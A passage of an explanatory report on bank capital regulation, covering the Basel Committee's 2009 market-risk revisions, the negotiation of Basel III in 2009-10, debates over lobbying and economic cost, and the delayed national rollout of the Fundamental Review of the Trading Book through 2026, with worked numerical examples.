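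The Committee was less willing to trust models for securitised products. Its members could not agree that any existing method captured the extra risks of all of them, so they imposed fixed charges based on credit ratings, as in the banking book. For a $10 million position, the standard charges were:

| Credit rating | Securitisation | Re-securitisation |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | $160,000 | $320,000 |
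| A+ to A− | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | $800,000 | $1.8 million |
| BB+ to BB− | $2.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Lower or, in most cases, unrated | Full deduction from capital | Full deduction from capital |

A re-securitisation is a package made from pieces of other packages, such as the bundles of mortgage securities that lost so much in the crisis. Banks approved to model their credit risk could use a second set of charges, which came to only $56,000 for the safest type of AAA security. A bank could leave securitised products in its VaR model, but it had to meet the fixed charge as well.

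These charges removed much of the advantage of moving a security from one book to the other. But they depended on credit ratings, so a bank still needed very little capital for a security that an agency had rated too highly.

The Committee made one exception to the fixed charges, for correlation trading. Banks in this business trade slices of the losses on a basket of companies. The holder of the riskiest slice loses money as soon as a few companies default, and the holder of the safest slice only if many do. The value of each slice depends on how likely the companies are to default together, hence the name. Traders usually offset part of the risk with credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A fixed charge on each position may barely reflect these hedges.

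A bank could use a model for this portfolio if its supervisor approved and the model covered every kind of price risk, again at a 99.9% confidence level over one year. The bank also had to run prescribed stress scenarios each week and report the results to its supervisor at least quarterly. If the results were bad, the supervisor could demand more capital.

The January draft had no such exception. The Committee added it after a round of comments, many of them from the industry, which suggests that banks won a concession, although the Committee did not describe it that way. The exception covered only products linked to companies whose debt or derivatives traded in a liquid market. It excluded re-securitisations and anything based on mortgages or consumer loans, so the products that had done the most damage still carried the fixed charges.

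### The formula and a worked case

For a bank that uses its own models and holds no securitised products, the new requirement is:

Capital = max(VaR yesterday, m_c × 60-day average VaR) + max(latest stressed VaR, m_s × 60-day average stressed VaR) + incremental charge

"Max" means the larger of the two amounts in brackets, and m_c and m_s are multipliers of at least three that supervisors set for each bank. The second term uses the latest available stressed VaR because the bank may calculate it only once a week. The incremental charge is the larger of the most recent result and the 12-week average, and has no multiplier.

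Suppose the bank from the earlier example has an average VaR of $20 million, an average stressed VaR of $35 million and an incremental charge of $50 million. Both multipliers are three. Yesterday's VaR would matter only if it had jumped above $60 million, three times its recent average, and the same goes for stressed VaR above $105 million. Now suppose that a crisis arrives. After some months the most recent year of prices looks as bad as the stress period, and average VaR rises to $35 million too:

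| $ million | Calm, old rule | Calm, new rule | Crisis, old rule | Crisis, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × average VaR | 60 | 60 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 × average stressed VaR | – | 105 | – | 105 |
| Incremental charge | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 215 | 105 | 260 |

In calm times the requirement rises from $60 million to $215 million, about 3.6 times the old amount. This slightly overstates the change, because the $60 million leaves out a surcharge for specific risk that the Committee abolished. The surcharge in effect raised the multiplier on that part of VaR from three to four. If specific risk made up $8 million of the bank's VaR, the old requirement was $68 million and the new one is about 3.2 times as large.

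The Committee expected stressed VaR to make the requirement swing less between good and bad times. It does in percentage terms, as the crisis raises the requirement by 75% under the old rule and 21% under the new one, but the dollar increase is $45 million under both. The bank enters the crisis with much more capital but still has to find the same additional amount during it.

The last column also illustrates the criticism that the formula counts the same risk twice. Once recent prices resemble the stress period, the bank holds $105 million for VaR and another $105 million for stressed VaR, although both figures measure the same portfolio under similar conditions. The credit charges can also overlap with the VaR charge, because a VaR model may already include the fall in bond prices that occurs when an agency downgrades a company.

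The Committee reduced one overlap by letting banks leave default and migration risk out of VaR for positions that the incremental charge covered. For correlation trading, it allowed "no adjustment for double counting" between the special model and the other measures. A supervisor could defend this as caution after years of requirements that had proved too low. But the total no longer corresponds to a loss of any particular probability, so it is hard to judge from the formula alone whether a bank has too much or too little capital.

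### What the revisions cost banks

The Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (2009) covers 43 banks in ten countries. Their capital requirements for market risk rose by 223.7% on average, to about 3.2 times the earlier level. The Basel Committee (2009) announced the results on 15 October and put the increase at two to three times then-current levels, excluding correlation trading.

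Increases varied widely around that average. The median bank's requirement rose by 102%. One bank's requirement fell by almost a fifth, while another's rose by 1,112.8%, a figure that American Banker's *Basel Rule on Trading to Force Capital Up* cited. Stressed VaR added an average of 110.8%, the incremental charge 102.7% and the charges for re-securitisations 92.7%. These averages do not add up to the total because different banks supplied data for each part. The median increase from the re-securitisation charges was only 1.8%, but the increase was much larger for the few banks that held a lot of re-securitisations.

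The study also found that the March 2008 decision to include downgrades and other risks made the incremental charge about a third higher, on average, than a charge for defaults alone.

The estimates were rough, and gaps in the study lowered them. Only 25 banks could estimate the incremental charge, for example, and when a bank supplied no data on part of the revisions, the Committee counted the increase as zero. The study also left out ordinary securitisations, because the Committee had changed their treatment after the study began. In October 2009, Risk.net published an article titled *Trading book rules fail to shed light on bank capital needs*.

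The Committee compared the new requirements with VaR from a calm date such as the end of 2006, where banks could supply it, rather than from the much more turbulent end of 2008, which made the percentages larger. This is a fair way to estimate the long-term effect, but banks' VaR had already risen by early 2009, so they did not suddenly need three times the capital they held then.

Trading was also a small part of most banks' business. Market risk accounted for 7.3% of the average bank's total capital requirement and 3.9% of the median bank's. The revisions therefore raised total requirements by 11.5% on average and by only 3.2% for the median bank, although one bank with a large trading business faced an increase of 85%. This probably made agreement easier, because few banks would have to raise much new capital to meet the tripled market-risk requirement.

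### Open questions and a later start

The Committee published the final text in July 2009 without confirming the numbers in the formula. It promised to review the multipliers, the size of the incremental charge and the three-month minimum in light of the impact study. In October it decided to leave them unchanged, so the numbers it had proposed in January, before it had the new data, became permanent.

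The rules for correlation trading took longer. In July 2009 the Committee had not yet chosen the stress scenarios that banks would have to run every week, and it planned to settle them with the industry by March 2010. It was also considering a floor, a minimum charge that would apply however low a bank's modelled risk was, but it needed a further impact study for this.

The Basel Committee's *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* (June 2010) set the floor at 8% of the fixed charge. If the fixed charge on a correlation portfolio was $100 million, a bank's model could reduce the special charge to as low as $8 million. The paper also eased the rule for other securitised products. In principle, a bank had to add the charge on positions that lose money when prices fall to the charge on positions that lose money when prices rise, but for the first two years it could use the larger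 of the two. With charges of $30 million and $20 million, it would need $30 million instead of $50 million. The Committee acknowledged the danger that banks would get credit for hedges between unrelated positions.

In the same announcement, the Committee estimated that the whole package would raise market-risk requirements by three to four times on average for large international banks. Its estimate eight months earlier, which left out correlation trading, had been two to three times.

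It also delayed the application date from 31 December 2010 to no later than 31 December 2011. It said supervisors needed more flexibility to implement the changes and review banks' new models. Of all the work involved, a summit deadline could do least to speed up these models, because banks had to build them and supervisors had to examine and approve them one by one.

The European Union kept to the new date, which it wrote into a directive in 2010, but the United States missed it. American Banker had noted in October 2009 that US regulators were a step behind on these rules, as they were on the rest of Basel II. Congress made their task harder in July 2010 by passing the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, which barred regulators from relying on credit ratings in their rules. The Committee's charges for securitised products depended on such ratings.

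The American agencies had to devise a substitute. They published their final rule in the Federal Register (2012), and it took effect on 1 January 2013. The Committee had agreed on the standard ten months after Lehman failed, and American banks began to follow it three and a half years after that. Another reform prompted by the crisis caused part of this delay.

### Same portfolios, different results

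Once the new models were in use, the Basel Committee checked whether they gave consistent results. It asked 15 international banks to calculate the capital they would need for the same 26 invented portfolios of mostly simple positions. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013) described a substantial gap between the lowest and highest results for a diversified portfolio. In *A slight oversight*, a newspaper commentary on the findings, Hay and Thal Larsen pointed out that one bank would have needed more than twice as much capital as another for identical holdings.

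Individual measures varied even more. According to *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review*, a Risk.net article, some banks' figures were 3% of the median and others were more than 2,500% of it. These extremes overstate the variation in a bank's total, because a bank holds many positions and the differences partly cancel out when it adds them up.

Supervisors caused some of the variation. Their multipliers ranged from 3 to 5.5, which alone explained about a quarter of the differences for the diversified portfolio. Much of the rest came from choices that the standard left to banks. Stefan Ingves, the Committee's chairman, called excessive variation "undesirable when it does not reflect actual risk-taking".

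A second study that year, reported in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), covered 17 banks and used more complicated products. The capital requirement ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million for a portfolio of simpler positions, and from €6.3 million to €19.7 million for one that included complex products. Applying a multiplier of three to every bank did not narrow the second range, so this time nearly all of the difference came from the models.

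The Committee traced some of the variation in banks' results to particular choices. When it applied the same data period, scaling method and way of picking the worst 1% to every bank, the variation in VaR fell by about a third. The incremental charge depended heavily on how likely banks thought each borrower was to default and how strongly they expected defaults to coincide. The treatment of downgrades, which the Committee had added in 2008, caused most of the variation in that charge.

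The evidence is mixed on whether haste caused these differences. The incremental charge was new, and in the first study its results varied more between banks than VaR results did. By the second study the gap had narrowed, perhaps because banks had gained experience and supervisors had by then approved all the models in the sample. But VaR results also varied considerably, even though banks had used VaR models for capital purposes since the 1990s. The Committee did not try to decide which banks were right, and it considered some variety useful because banks that all use the same model may all try to sell at the same time.

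In correlation trading, the ten participating banks' results varied more for the special model than for VaR, stressed VaR or the incremental charge. They varied most for the "fixed" charge that was supposed to limit the model. All ten banks used a version of that charge that depended on their own estimates of default risk, so the 8% floor was a percentage of a number that varied more than the model's result. The floor determined the charge on the real portfolios of four banks, but most of the ten were winding the business down by then, so the practical damage was limited.

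The Committee responded by restricting banks' modelling choices in the FRTB, but the 2009 measures remained in use after that plan's first deadlines. The European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 European banks that still calculated them. The Authority scores the gap between the banks one-quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking. The average score was 14% for VaR, 27% for stressed VaR and 43% for the incremental charge. A score of 14% means that the higher bank's figure is about a third larger than the lower one's, and a score of 43% means that it is two and a half times as large.

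These scores are not directly comparable with the 2013 results, because the Authority uses different portfolios and a different measure of variation. In the Authority's series, the score for the incremental charge was 49% in 2020 and has stayed above 40% since, so any convergence has been slow. For stressed VaR, part of the variation comes from the 2009 decision to let each bank propose its own stress period. When the Authority looked only at banks that used 2008–09, their figures were closer together.

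## How Basel III was agreed in a year

The Basel Committee announced a wider programme in July 2009, on the same day it published the market-risk revisions. Banks would build up capital in good times and draw it down in bad ones, hold better-quality capital and meet a leverage ratio. GHOS approved the outline on 6 September 2009 and agreed on the main numbers 371 days later, on 12 September 2010. The Committee published the full text of Basel III that December.

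The negotiators worked from instructions that G20 leaders gave in London in April 2009. According to the G20 progress report dated the day they met, the Committee was to review minimum capital levels and make recommendations in 2010. The minimum would not rise until the recovery was assured, and banks could run down capital they held above it if this helped them keep lending. Because the leaders wanted rules agreed early but applied later, a finance minister could support tougher standards without forcing banks to find new capital in the middle of a recession.

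### From a mandate to a draft

GHOS settled the outline the day after the G20 finance ministers called for more and better capital. Its decisions appear in the Basel Committee's *Comprehensive response to the global banking crisis* (2009). Common equity would have to make up most of a bank's Tier 1 capital, the capital that absorbs losses first. Banks would also have to meet a leverage ratio and a minimum liquidity standard, and hold capital buffers above the minimum capital requirement. The statement contained no percentages. GHOS gave the Committee until the end of 2009 to publish proposals and until the end of 2010 to set the numbers, and it promised that the phase-in would not impede the recovery.

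The Basel Committee published its draft, *Strengthening the resilience of the banking sector* (2009), on 17 December 2009. Its summary noted that the existing standard let a bank hold common equity of as little as 2% of its risk-weighted assets, before some important deductions for assets that may be worth little in a crisis. These assets include goodwill (the premium a bank paid when it took over another firm) and deferred tax assets (future tax savings that the bank can often use only if it makes a profit). The Committee proposed to subtract these items from common equity itself.

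The draft also set out two liquidity ratios. The first compares what a bank could sell quickly with the cash it would lose in a bad month:

Liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days

The liquidity coverage ratio must be at least 100%. Supervisors specify the month of stress it covers, in which rating agencies downgrade the bank, some depositors leave and other lenders refuse to renew their loans. The net stable funding ratio covers a year and compares a bank's stable funding with the amount its assets require. A bank that funds long-term loans with money it must repay next week scores poorly on this ratio. Many European banks had financed their dollar assets in much this way before 2008.

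The Committee still left out the capital percentages because it wanted to see the results of an impact study before choosing them. It allowed 120 days for comments, a month more than usual. The Basel Committee's *Consultative proposals to strengthen the resilience of the banking sector* (2009) set a target of implementation by the end of 2012. GHOS met again in January 2010 and asked for a finished package by the end of that year (Basel Committee, 2010).

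Banks received instructions for the study in February 2010, and supervisors sent the first results to the Committee's secretariat in May. Unlike in the market-risk revisions, the Committee waited for the data from 263 banks before it set the main requirements. The results became public only in December.

### The concessions of July 2010

By the middle of 2010, the banks and several governments were pressing for changes to the Committee's draft. *News sweep* (Barr, 2010) carried a Fortune headline in which Sheila Bair, then chair of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, complained that bank lobbyists were "bullying" the Committee. The Risk.net article *No changes yet as Basel III redrafting looms* described the Committee as standing by its draft, at least until its meeting on 14–15 July.

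It gave ground soon afterwards. On 26 July GHOS announced a deal on the design of the package, published in the Basel Committee's *The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision reach broad agreement* (2010). The law firm account Mayer Brown's *Basel III Capital and Liquidity Reforms Modified but Remain Largely Intact* (2010) and the text of the annex carried by ForexLive show what had changed since December:

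| Subject | December 2009 draft | July 2010 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Large stakes in other financial firms, rights to fees for servicing mortgages, some deferred tax assets | Deduct in full | Count up to 10% of common equity each, 15% together |
| Offsetting derivatives in the leverage ratio | Count each contract separately | Count the net amount |
| Stable retail deposits that leave in the bad month | At least 7.5% | At least 5% |
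| Less stable retail deposits that leave | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Net stable funding ratio | Part of the package planned for the end of 2012 | Revise the design; no minimum before 2018 |
| Leverage ratio | Part of the package planned for the end of 2012 | Test at 3%; binding from 2018 |

A bank with $100 billion of stable retail deposits needed $2.5 billion less in liquid assets under the lower outflow rate. The Committee also widened the range of eligible assets by allowing up to 40% of the stock to come from a second class, which included highly rated company bonds counted at 85% of their value.

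Barclays and Germany were among the clear beneficiaries. Barclays shares rose 7.6% the next day, according to *Germany Holds Out for Better Deal at Basel*, a Wall Street Journal report (Blackstone and Enrich, 2010). Analysts had feared that the draft would penalise the bank for its stakes in the fund manager BlackRock and the South African bank Absa. German officials had lobbied against the leverage ratio, partly out of concern for Deutsche Bank, and they gained a delay until 2018.

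Germany nevertheless withheld its approval, and a footnote to the agreement recorded that one country still had concerns. Germany's savings banks and regional state banks relied on "silent participations", non-voting stakes that often had a repayment date. Most other countries wanted very little of banks' core capital to take this form. Germany also wanted members to settle the definition of capital and the amount required at the same time. It argued that they could not judge the effect of a strict definition until they knew how much of that capital a bank would need. *Berlin expects to agree Basel accord* (2010), a summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Germany's chief bank supervisor, Jochen Sanio, still expected an agreement on schedule.

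A few countries had a more practical difficulty with the liquidity rules. Banking Day's *Basel III battle heating up* explained that the governments of Australia, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia had so little debt that local banks might be unable to buy enough government bonds to comply. The July agreement promised separate standards for such cases.

### The numbers

With the design mostly fixed, the argument moved to the percentages. Banking Day relayed reports shortly before the September meeting that the leaders of the United States, France, Germany and Japan had become involved. Committee officials had reportedly suggested a Tier 1 minimum of 5%, while other sources mentioned 6%, and the additional buffer would be 2% or 2.5%. On 12 September GHOS chose the higher number in both cases, as the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital*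 (2010) reported:

| Share of risk-weighted assets | Common equity | Tier 1 capital | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old minimum | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| New minimum | 4.5% | 6% | 8% |
| New minimum plus conservation buffer | 7% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

Tier 1 capital is common equity plus instruments that the bank never has to repay and on which it can stop payments. Total capital also includes instruments that absorb losses after Tier 1 capital does.

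Unlike the minimum, the 2.5% conservation buffer is capital that a bank may use in bad times, but the bank must then keep a set share of its profits until it has rebuilt the buffer. In 2007–08 many banks kept paying large dividends and bonuses while their losses grew, because the first bank to cut these payments would have looked weak. The new rule restricts the payments for every bank that has drawn down its buffer to the same level.

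National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% when lending is growing dangerously fast. The Committee thought a country might need it only once every 10 to 20 years, according to Mayer Brown. The consultation on it ended on 10 September 2010, two days before GHOS announced the buffer's range.

An invented bank shows the effect of the new definition and the new percentages together. Its figures are close to the average for large banks in the impact study. It has $11 billion of common equity, of which the new rules disallow $4 billion. Its risk-weighted assets rise from $100 billion to $120 billion, mainly because of the tougher treatment of trading and derivatives:

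| $ billion | Old rules | Basel III in full |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity that counts | 11 | 7 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 100 | 120 |
| Common equity ratio | 11% | 5.8% |
| Minimum common equity | 2 | 5.4 |
| Minimum plus conservation buffer | – | 8.4 |

The bank's reported ratio almost halves, to 5.8%, although it has not lost any money. Its common equity requirement, including the buffer, rises from $2 billion to $8.4 billion. It meets the new minimum but is $1.4 billion short of the full buffer. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010) divides the buffer into four equal bands, and the bank falls in the third, so it must keep 60% of its profits and can pay out the rest.

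Suppose the same bank has $7.5 billion of Tier 1 capital and total exposures of $270 billion. Its leverage ratio is 2.8%, the average for large banks in the study, and it needs another $600 million of Tier 1 capital to reach 3%. At 3%, a bank can have about $33 of exposures for each dollar of Tier 1 capital.

G20 leaders endorsed the agreement at their Seoul summit in November without renegotiating the numbers. The Committee settled the details at a meeting that ended on 1 December and published the text on 16 December 2010. The Mondaq bulletin *Basel Committee releases Basel III rules text* found the text consistent with the September deal on capital, with some clarifications.

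### Early agreement, late application

Governments argued at least as much about when the rules would take effect as about how strict they would be. Mother Jones' *Basel III Update* (2010) quotes a June Wall Street Journal report that France, Germany and Japan wanted up to ten years before the rules applied in full. American and British officials were ready to accept a gradual timetable. Geithner said he was "perfectly comfortable" negotiating a reasonable transition period if it helped others live with the new standards.

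GHOS agreed on this timetable in September:

| From 1 January | Minimum common equity | Conservation buffer | Total | Share of new deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | – | 3.5% | – |
| 2014 | 4% | – | 4% | 20% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | – | 4.5% | 40% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7% | 100% |

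The deductions matter as much as the percentages. In 2017 the invented bank has to subtract only $3.2 billion of its $4 billion in deductions, so its ratio is 6.5% against a requirement of 5.75%. Even if it has saved none of its profits since 2010, it doesn't fall short until 2018, when it needs another $650 million. Such a bank could support the agreement in 2010 knowing it had seven years to earn the money. Investors might press it to raise its capital sooner, as they had already pressed many banks to do after the crisis.

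Existing capital had even longer transition periods. Capital that governments had injected during the crisis would count until 2018. Instruments that no longer qualified as Tier 1 or total capital would be phased out over ten years from 2013. GHOS allowed the same ten-year phase-out for certain common equity instruments of banks that were not joint-stock companies. These terms closely fit the silent participations in Germany's public-sector banks, so they probably helped win Germany's approval.

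The Committee set observation periods for the untested ratios. Supervisors would collect data on the leverage ratio from 2011, and banks would calculate it alongside the capital ratios from 2013 and publish it from 2015. The Committee could adjust the definition or the 3% figure in the first half of 2017, before the ratio became binding in 2018. The observation periods for both liquidity ratios also began in 2011. The coverage ratio would become a minimum standard in 2015 and the stable funding ratio in 2018, and a review clause let the Committee correct unintended effects. Members who doubted a ratio could therefore accept it in 2010 and reopen the details later.

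The Committee also postponed several subjects altogether. Some were central to the crisis, but none had to be settled before the Seoul summit. The Committee planned to continue working in the first half of 2011 on how much extra capital the largest banks should hold. It was still considering contingent capital, which is debt that turns into shares when a bank is in trouble. It aimed to finish the trading-book review by the end of 2011, and it was also reviewing the rules for securitisation, including their reliance on credit ratings.

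Members took a year to agree on the main capital numbers, but the last of those numbers would not apply until more than ten years after Lehman failed. The planned completion date had moved from the end of 2012 to 2019 during the negotiations, and each country still had to write the rules into its own law.

### The dispute over economic cost

The argument for delay was that the new rules could harm the economy. Clark recalled in *A crucial month for Basel III calibration* that critics in early 2010 thought the draft could severely weaken the banks and stifle the recovery. A bank that needs more capital may charge more for loans or make fewer of them, so companies invest less.

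The two sides disagreed widely about the size of this effect. In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for large international banks, estimated that reform would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015 than it would otherwise have been. In December the Macroeconomic Assessment Group, which the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee had set up, published its final estimate that the agreed capital requirements would reduce output by at most 0.22%, with the largest reduction coming after almost nine years.

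Part of this gap comes from the timetable. When the banks' association made its estimate, the Committee was still aiming for the end of 2012, while the official group's final figure allowed for the long phase-in. The two groups also made different assumptions about how much banks would have to pay for new capital and how much of that cost they would pass on to borrowers. In 2011, economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that Basel III would reduce annual growth by 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points. Over five years, that would lower output by about 0.25 to 0.75 per cent, more than the official estimate but far less than the banks' one.

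The Basel Committee's *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (2010) estimated that the large banks in its sample would have needed another €165 billion in capital to reach 4.5% at the end of 2009, and €577 billion to reach 7%. Their combined profits after tax that year were €209 billion. Even if they had paid no dividends, they would have needed almost three years of profits at that rate to close the larger gap. This supports having some transition period, but hardly one lasting until 2019.

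These figures assume that banks do nothing to adapt. The Committee warned against comparing them with industry estimates, which usually allow for profits and for steps that banks take to reduce their requirements.

### Did the banks weaken the result?

Before the Committee published its draft, the political scientist Ranjit Lall (2009) argued that large banks had captured the regulators who wrote Basel II, and that the same was likely to happen with a Basel III. After the negotiations, Lall (2011) concluded in *From failure to failure* that it had.

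Lall argues that the groups who arrive first have the most influence, because rules are made in stages and an early decision becomes hard to reverse once regulators and banks have invested in it. The first to arrive tend to be those with the best information about what regulators are planning. In banking, these are the large international banks, whose lobbyists often know the regulators personally. They would lose this advantage if parliaments examined each agreement closely, but few legislators can do that with technical capital rules.

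The Institute of International Finance began lobbying in 1997 for banks to use their own models of credit risk. The Committee's first draft of Basel II, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs, but it was an integral part of the second draft in 2001. Associations of small banks objected then, but one of their officials told Lall that the approach was "already set in stone". An official study later found that capital requirements could fall by up to 26.7% for banks with the most advanced models and would rise by 1.7% for those on the standard approach.

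Lall wrote in *Ensuring Equitable Reform in Global Financial Governance* that the Committee "progressively watered down" its Basel III proposals between 2009 and 2011, and that large international banks gained most. The July 2010 changes fit the first claim, since nearly all of them made the rules easier to meet. Investment Executive linked the softer deductions to industry lobbying. Large banks had the most to gain from some changes, such as the netting of derivatives.

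*The political economy of financial regulation*, a study of Basel II and Basel III that uses leaked Basel Committee voting records, finds that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a rule if its country's leading bank opposed it. This suggests that banks influenced regulators but does not prove it, because a regulator may share a bank's worries about the national economy without having given in to its lobbyists.

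The impact study indicates that Basel III was harder on large banks than on smaller ones. Large banks' average common equity ratio fell from 11.1% to 5.7% under the new definitions, while that of smaller banks fell from 10.7% to 7.8%. Large banks' risk-weighted assets rose by 23%, compared with 4% for smaller banks, and the smaller banks needed only €25 billion to reach the 7% target. The largest banks, which had stood to gain the most under Basel II, faced by far the largest increase in requirements under Basel III.

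However, the study compares the final package with the old rules, while Lall complains partly that the package was weaker than the draft. Even if large banks faced the biggest increase, lobbying could have spared them a larger one. The December draft contained no capital percentages, so nobody can measure how far lobbying lowered them. Reports from just before the September meeting suggest that the stricter side won, at least in the last weeks.

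Lall's theory also fits Basel III less well than Basel II. Heads of government followed the negotiations, set their deadline and took part in the final bargaining, so the regulators were not working out of sight. Germany's savings banks were not early insiders with an international lobby, yet their government obtained a long transition for them late in the talks. The German authorities also did more than defend their banks. Wilson (2010) reported in the Financial Times that participants in the talks believed the authorities had used the negotiations to push the weak regional state banks into a long-overdue restructuring.

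## The slow passage from agreed standards to national law

In 2010 the Basel Committee expected to finish its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) by the end of 2011, but it didn't finish until January 2019. Nearly eight years later, banks in the United States, the European Union and Britain still calculate the capital for their trading books under the 2009 revisions, which the review was supposed to replace.

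Basel III had a long but fixed timetable. The dates for the FRTB have changed repeatedly, mostly after the Committee had agreed on a text and left national authorities to apply it.

### Why the Committee wanted to replace its own rules

The 2009 revisions kept VaR, which ignores the size of the rarest losses. The main change in the FRTB is from VaR to expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a threshold. Suppose a bank looks back over 200 trading days. Its one-day VaR at 1% is the loss that it exceeded on only two of those days, which is the third-largest loss. Expected shortfall under the FRTB averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes, here the worst five days:

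| Portfolio | Five worst daily losses ($ million) | VaR | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | $8 million | $8 million |
| B | 100, 9, 8, 7, 6 | $8 million | $26 million |

Expected shortfall is more than three times as high for B, although VaR is the same. The two measures nearly coincide when losses follow a bell curve. In that case, VaR at 1% is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% is 2.34. Switching from VaR to expected shortfall therefore makes little difference for a portfolio with ordinary risks, but it raises the capital requirement for one that occasionally has very large losses.

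In the example, a single day contributes $20 million of B's $26 million, so the result depends heavily on whether the bank's data include that day. Expected shortfall is also harder to check. A supervisor can check VaR by counting how often losses exceeded it, but needs far more data to test an average of rare losses. The Committee kept VaR for these checks.

Other parts of the FRTB address specific faults in the 2009 revisions. A single measure based on a period of stress replaces the sum of VaR and stressed VaR, which removes one source of double counting. Banks must assume they need between 10 and 120 days to exit a position, depending on the type of risk. The new default charge leaves out downgrades, which had caused most of the variation between banks in the incremental charge. Banks may no longer use models to set capital for securitised products. For everything else, supervisors approve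 models one trading desk at a time, and desks without approval use standard formulas.

### Two attempts at a final text

The Committee consulted on the FRTB in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and published what it thought was the final text in January 2016. It wanted banks to report under the new rules by the end of 2019.

According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), GHOS asked the Committee in December 2017 to look at the FRTB again because of technical problems with its calibration. The calibration is the set of numbers that determine how much capital a bank must hold against a given risk. The Committee published the corrected version in January 2019. Its members agreed to apply it from 1 January 2022, but postponed this to 1 January 2023 when the pandemic began.

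When GHOS ordered the correction, it also approved most of the rest of the final Basel III package. The package contains new standard formulas for loans and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. It also contains the output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain by using its own models. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the formulas give $200 billion and the bank's models give $120 billion, the bank must use $145 billion.

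Applying all of this on one date made technical sense because the floor covers trading as well as lending. But the shared date also tied the trading rules to a much larger package, so a country still arguing over mortgages or operational risk could delay the FRTB too.

### Where the FRTB applies

Canada and Japan had put the FRTB into force by the middle of 2024, according to the European Commission, which reported in June 2026 that most members of the Basel Committee had made progress. The jurisdictions that were still late include the ones with the largest trading banks:

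| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 | Main rules for trading-book models now |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | In force | FRTB |
| European Union | Applies from 1 January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 | 2009 revisions |
| Britain | Standard formulas from 1 January 2027, models from 1 January 2028 | 2009 revisions |
| United States | Final rule expected within weeks | 2009 revisions |

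Britain's split date suggests that banks there with approved models will keep using older models for a year after the standard formulas change.

Even where the FRTB is in force, few banks use its new internal models, the part on which the Committee spent the most effort. The Commission refers to a "very limited adoption worldwide" of these models. A bank can comply by using the standard formulas for every desk, in which case its capital requirement does not depend on expected shortfall, a measure that only the models use.

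### How the EU postponed its own law

The EU brought in the FRTB in two stages. Its 2019 regulation obliged banks to report what their requirement would be, but not to meet it. The 2024 regulation made the requirement binding from 1 January 2025.

Legislators also required the Commission to monitor how other countries were applying the FRTB. If those countries departed from it significantly, the Commission could postpone the European start date by up to two years and amend the rules for up to three years. The stated reason was that banks can easily compete across borders in wholesale markets, where the customers are mostly other financial firms and large companies.

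The Commission used the first power in July 2024, the month the regulation entered into force, to move the date to 1 January 2026. It explained that the United States had not applied the FRTB or made clear when or how it would. In June 2025 it moved the date again, to 1 January 2027, because other jurisdictions had made little progress, and after that it had no power to postpone further.

After a consultation over the winter, it then used its power to amend, adopting a set of relief measures on 4 June 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had three months to object and could extend that by another three. Unless either objected, the measures were to apply for three years from the new application date of 1 January 2027.

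Several of the measures make it easier for banks to keep using models. One relaxes a test that compares the daily profit and loss in a trading desk's risk model with the figure from the bank's own pricing systems. Under the Committee's standard, a desk that fails the test must use the standard formulas. The Commission found that desks were failing for reasons that might be unrelated to the quality of their models. One known problem is that a well-hedged desk makes and loses so little that small discrepancies look large. Until the end of 2029, supervisors will see the test results, but the results will not affect capital requirements.

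Another measure concerns risks with few real prices. A bank can include a risk in its main model only if it has enough verifiable prices from the past 12 months. Otherwise the risk carries a separate, usually higher capital charge. The Commission lowered the required number of prices and let banks reduce it further for new products. If the minimum were 24 prices a year, for example, a bond issued three months ago would need only six.

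The largest concession is an optional multiplier for any bank whose requirement would rise. The bank works out its requirement under the FRTB, including the other relief, and scales it back down to what it would have been under the old rules. Two invented banks show the effect:

| € million | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement under the old rules | 100 | 100 |
| Requirement under the FRTB with the other relief | 140 | 80 |
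| Multiplier | 0.71 | None |
| Requirement until the end of 2029 | 100 | 80 |

Bank B keeps its reduction, and Bank A avoids its increase. Together they need €180 million in capital, less than the €200 million under the old rules or the €220 million under the FRTB without the multiplier. The Committee began the review because banks had held too little capital against trading losses. For their first three years in Europe, the resulting rules cannot raise the market-risk requirement of any bank that takes up the option.

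The multiplier also keeps the 2009 revisions in use. Banks must recalibrate it every three months using their previous approach, so a bank that uses models and wants the relief has to keep running its old calculation alongside the new one. The FRTB will formally apply in the EU from January, but the older rules will still determine how much capital such a bank must hold.

### Three American versions

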